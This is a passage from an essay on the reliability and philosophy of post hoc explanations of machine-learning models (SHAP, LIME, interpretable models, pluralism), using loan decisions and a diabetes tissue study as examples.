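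Dividing each SHAP value by the applicant's distance from the average removes this confusion. In the loan data, this correction raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. The remaining errors are more worrying, because neither corrected SHAP values nor LIME recovered all the signs and rankings, even for a network that separated approvals from refusals almost perfectly.

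The study also averaged explanations, which gives some evidence about whether their errors are independent. Averaging SHAP and LIME scores for one network did not help. Averaging LIME scores over ten accurate networks improved their signs and rankings, but averaging SHAP values over the same networks made no significant difference. The LIME result is what one would expect if explainers of one network share its mistakes and different networks make somewhat different ones.

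A final test used real home-loan applications, where nobody knows the true effects, so the study treated the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the truth. It found that its recommended procedure brought SHAP and LIME closer to those coefficients. But the regression is one of many models that might fit the data, so the test only measures agreement with a model that economists find credible, which may be wrong.

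### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The study concludes that researchers should use post hoc explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. It cites Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to look for features that mattered to restaurant survival, and then estimated the features' effects with a causal inference method.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses this division of labour to defend post hoc methods in science. Oh argues that an explanation can describe a model imperfectly as long as scientists state its limits and check what it suggests against evidence. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers have usually concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the study's most accurate network relied more on other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations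 also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells.

Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from the fat cells to the islets. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index, the distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes. This conclusion depends on the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanation that prompted them had been a poor account of the network.

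The best case for post hoc explanation in science is that it can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test, which makes the selection problem much less serious. If two explainers suggest different hypotheses, researchers can test both. Selection still affects which hypotheses get tested, because laboratories can't test them all. It can also weaken the test unless researchers use fresh samples. A researcher who tries 20 explainers on some tissue samples and then tests the most striking suggestion on the same samples has had 20 opportunities to find a pattern that arose by chance.

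A test must also have a real chance of failing. SHAP and LIME alone don't provide such a test, because they rank the features of any model, even one trained on meaningless data. An analyst could create one by shuffling the recorded outcomes, retraining the model and explaining it again. If the top feature's score is as large as before, the original score is not evidence of a pattern.

Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and having no measure of how close an explanation must be to count as adequately bounded. Hancox-Li also values explanations as a source of hypotheses, but adds that robust ones are more worth pursuing. The two positions are compatible because a laboratory can use robustness to decide what to test first, and the test can then settle more than any amount of agreement between explainers.

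### Choosing an interpretable model instead

Rudin sees the existence of many good models as an opportunity. If many models predict equally well, some are likely to be simple enough to read, and an expert can add sensible constraints without losing accuracy. An organisation can then use one of these models and drop post hoc explanation. It doesn't have to choose a kernel width or check whether a surrogate matches the black box, because people can read the model that makes the decisions.

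A readable model avoids the errors an explainer would add. Suppose a model has the right sign for a feature 90% of the time, and an explainer reports the model's sign correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the explanation has the right sign 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, where the second term covers cases in which the two errors cancel out. With a readable model, the figure stays at 90%.

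Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that interpretable models are preferable where they predict as well as black boxes, which recent results suggest they often do on tabular data. When an interpretable model of borrowers predicts less well than a black box, it is still easier to describe accurately, but it describes the borrowers less accurately.

An organisation that follows Rudin's approach still has to choose among interpretable models. Breiman's three regressions were all easy to read and had about the same error, but they had hardly any variables in common. Hancox-Li doubts that expert knowledge will usually narrow the choice to one model when many features are causally entangled. The organisation then picks from those that remain, and it may prefer the model whose reasons look best. The model it chooses will at least be easy to inspect.

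A readable model can also be explained in more than one way. The investment model 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ is fully transparent, but someone still has to decide whether to tell the saver about the weights or the amounts. An interpretable model guarantees that every such explanation can be checked, which is a real advantage over LIME, but it doesn't determine which one to give.

### Explanations as idealizations

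Critics often object that post hoc explanation only rationalises. Because a surrogate works differently from the network it imitates and sometimes gives different outputs, they say it cannot provide real understanding. Oh replies that successful scientific models also simplify and depart from the truth.

The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every gas. Someone who learns it can still understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Leaving out the attraction makes the law easy to use, and a physicist can also learn from the omission that attraction makes little difference under ordinary conditions. By the same reasoning, a linear surrogate could show which features matter near one input even though the network is not linear anywhere.

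This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation must be perfectly accurate. It is less clear that it covers LIME as people use it. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, but a LIME chart usually comes with no indication of where it fails. LIME may also leave out a seventh feature only because the analyst asked for six, even if the seventh matters almost as much as the sixth. A reader who took the omission to mean the feature was negligible would be wrong.

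Stating the range each explanation covers resolves some conflicts between explanations. For the cubic model, a slope of −2.4 between −1 and 1 and a slope of 2.4 between −3 and 3 are both reasonable simplifications, and they contradict each other only if the analyst leaves out the ranges. The analyst still has to choose which range to report, and idealization provides no criterion for choosing it.

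Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations. First, what counts as an explanation might depend entirely on who receives it. Second, simplification makes explanations partly false. A complete history of one prediction, with all the training data and every weight, would be true, but nobody could understand it. Simplifying it enough for people to understand usually distorts it.

According to Räz, neither threat is wholly avoidable, but both have limits. Choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. If someone asks which small changes would reverse a refusal, the answer depends on where the model's decisions change, whatever that person would prefer. Simplifications must at least be labeled, though Räz warns that the labels tend to be lost when later work repeats the explanation.

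Räz's notion of objectivity differs from Hancox-Li's. If a lender truthfully reports that its model puts a weight of 0.8 on one agency's score, the explanation is factual, understandable and independent of anyone's taste, so it would satisfy Räz. But it reveals almost nothing about borrowers if a model with a weight of 0.2 would have predicted repayment just as well.

### Who decides what the explanation is for

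Pluralists hold that there are several legitimate kinds of explanation and that no single standard fits them all. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four:

- **Diagnostic explanations** expose a model's inner mechanisms.
- **Explication explanations** make an output understandable to a person.
- **Expectation explanations** support stable generalisations about how the model behaves.
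- **Role explanations** justify using the model in its social setting.

The explanations differ in what each could help someone change. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know which part to alter, and an official deciding whether a bank should use the model needs to know how staff act on its output. Yao also distinguishes truth from understanding, since an explanation can achieve one without the other.

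Pluralism explains why a bank might properly give its engineers and its customers different explanations of the same refusal, but it does not justify every explanation. A lender could use either of two Shapley rankings with different baselines to explain the same output to the same applicant, who would still need to know why the lender chose that one. Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but says nobody has yet identified them.

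Choosing which question an explanation should answer is partly a value judgement. A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what to change about themselves and takes the model as given. Räz points out that the applicant might have better grounds for asking why the lender used this model, or why it automated the decision at all. A lender that offers only counterfactuals leaves those questions unanswered, even if the counterfactuals are accurate.

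Values also affect how many models must agree on a pattern before someone acts on it, but they don't make the pattern itself a matter of opinion. A laboratory looking for its next experiment can act on a pattern that appears in six of ten good models, because a false lead would waste some time. A hospital should require far more agreement before withholding a treatment because of the same pattern.

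Some writers prefer to treat explanation as a conversation in which the person asking decides what comes next, as when Jane's stakeholders at the bank kept asking new questions. The explanation is then more likely to address what people want to know, but the conversation can end with everyone satisfied by a wrong answer.

### What to tell someone who is not an expert

Hancox-Li argues that giving a lay person the explanation from one model, when a hundred others performed equally well, can be "a form of miseducation". This applies even to Rudin's approach, where the explanation is exactly true of the model. People who have been refused a loan tend to hear the explanation as a justification, and they expect a justification to rest on how the world works. If they later learnt about the other models, they might also reasonably feel that the lender had withheld something. A data scientist would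 be less likely to be misled, because they know that choosing one model from many is routine.

A lender can word its notice as a claim about the model, such as "Our model counted your short credit history against you," which doesn't imply that short histories cause defaults. Hancox-Li worries that applicants will draw that conclusion anyway. The paper reports no experiment showing that they do, but Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had a similar warning, and their trust still depended on which explanation they saw.

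Hancox-Li notes that most of the students who could explore different explanations did not trust the tool, and distrust was arguably the right response to that model. If the aim is for people to trust a model only when trust is warranted, this small result counts in favour of showing them several explanations.

Length is a more practical difficulty. Räz describes a dilemma in simplifying an expert explanation for a lay reader. The simple version can mislead if it doesn't say what it leaves out, but a full account of the omissions may make it as overwhelming as the original. An expert could guide each reader through the differences, but that is expensive.

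A lender might need to add only one sentence to the explanation it gives a refused applicant. The lender could report that nine of ten equally accurate models would also have led to a refusal, but that credit history would have been the main reason in only four. The applicant could understand this without knowing what a Shapley value is, and would learn that the refusal was more robust than the reason for it, although the lender would still choose which ten models to count.
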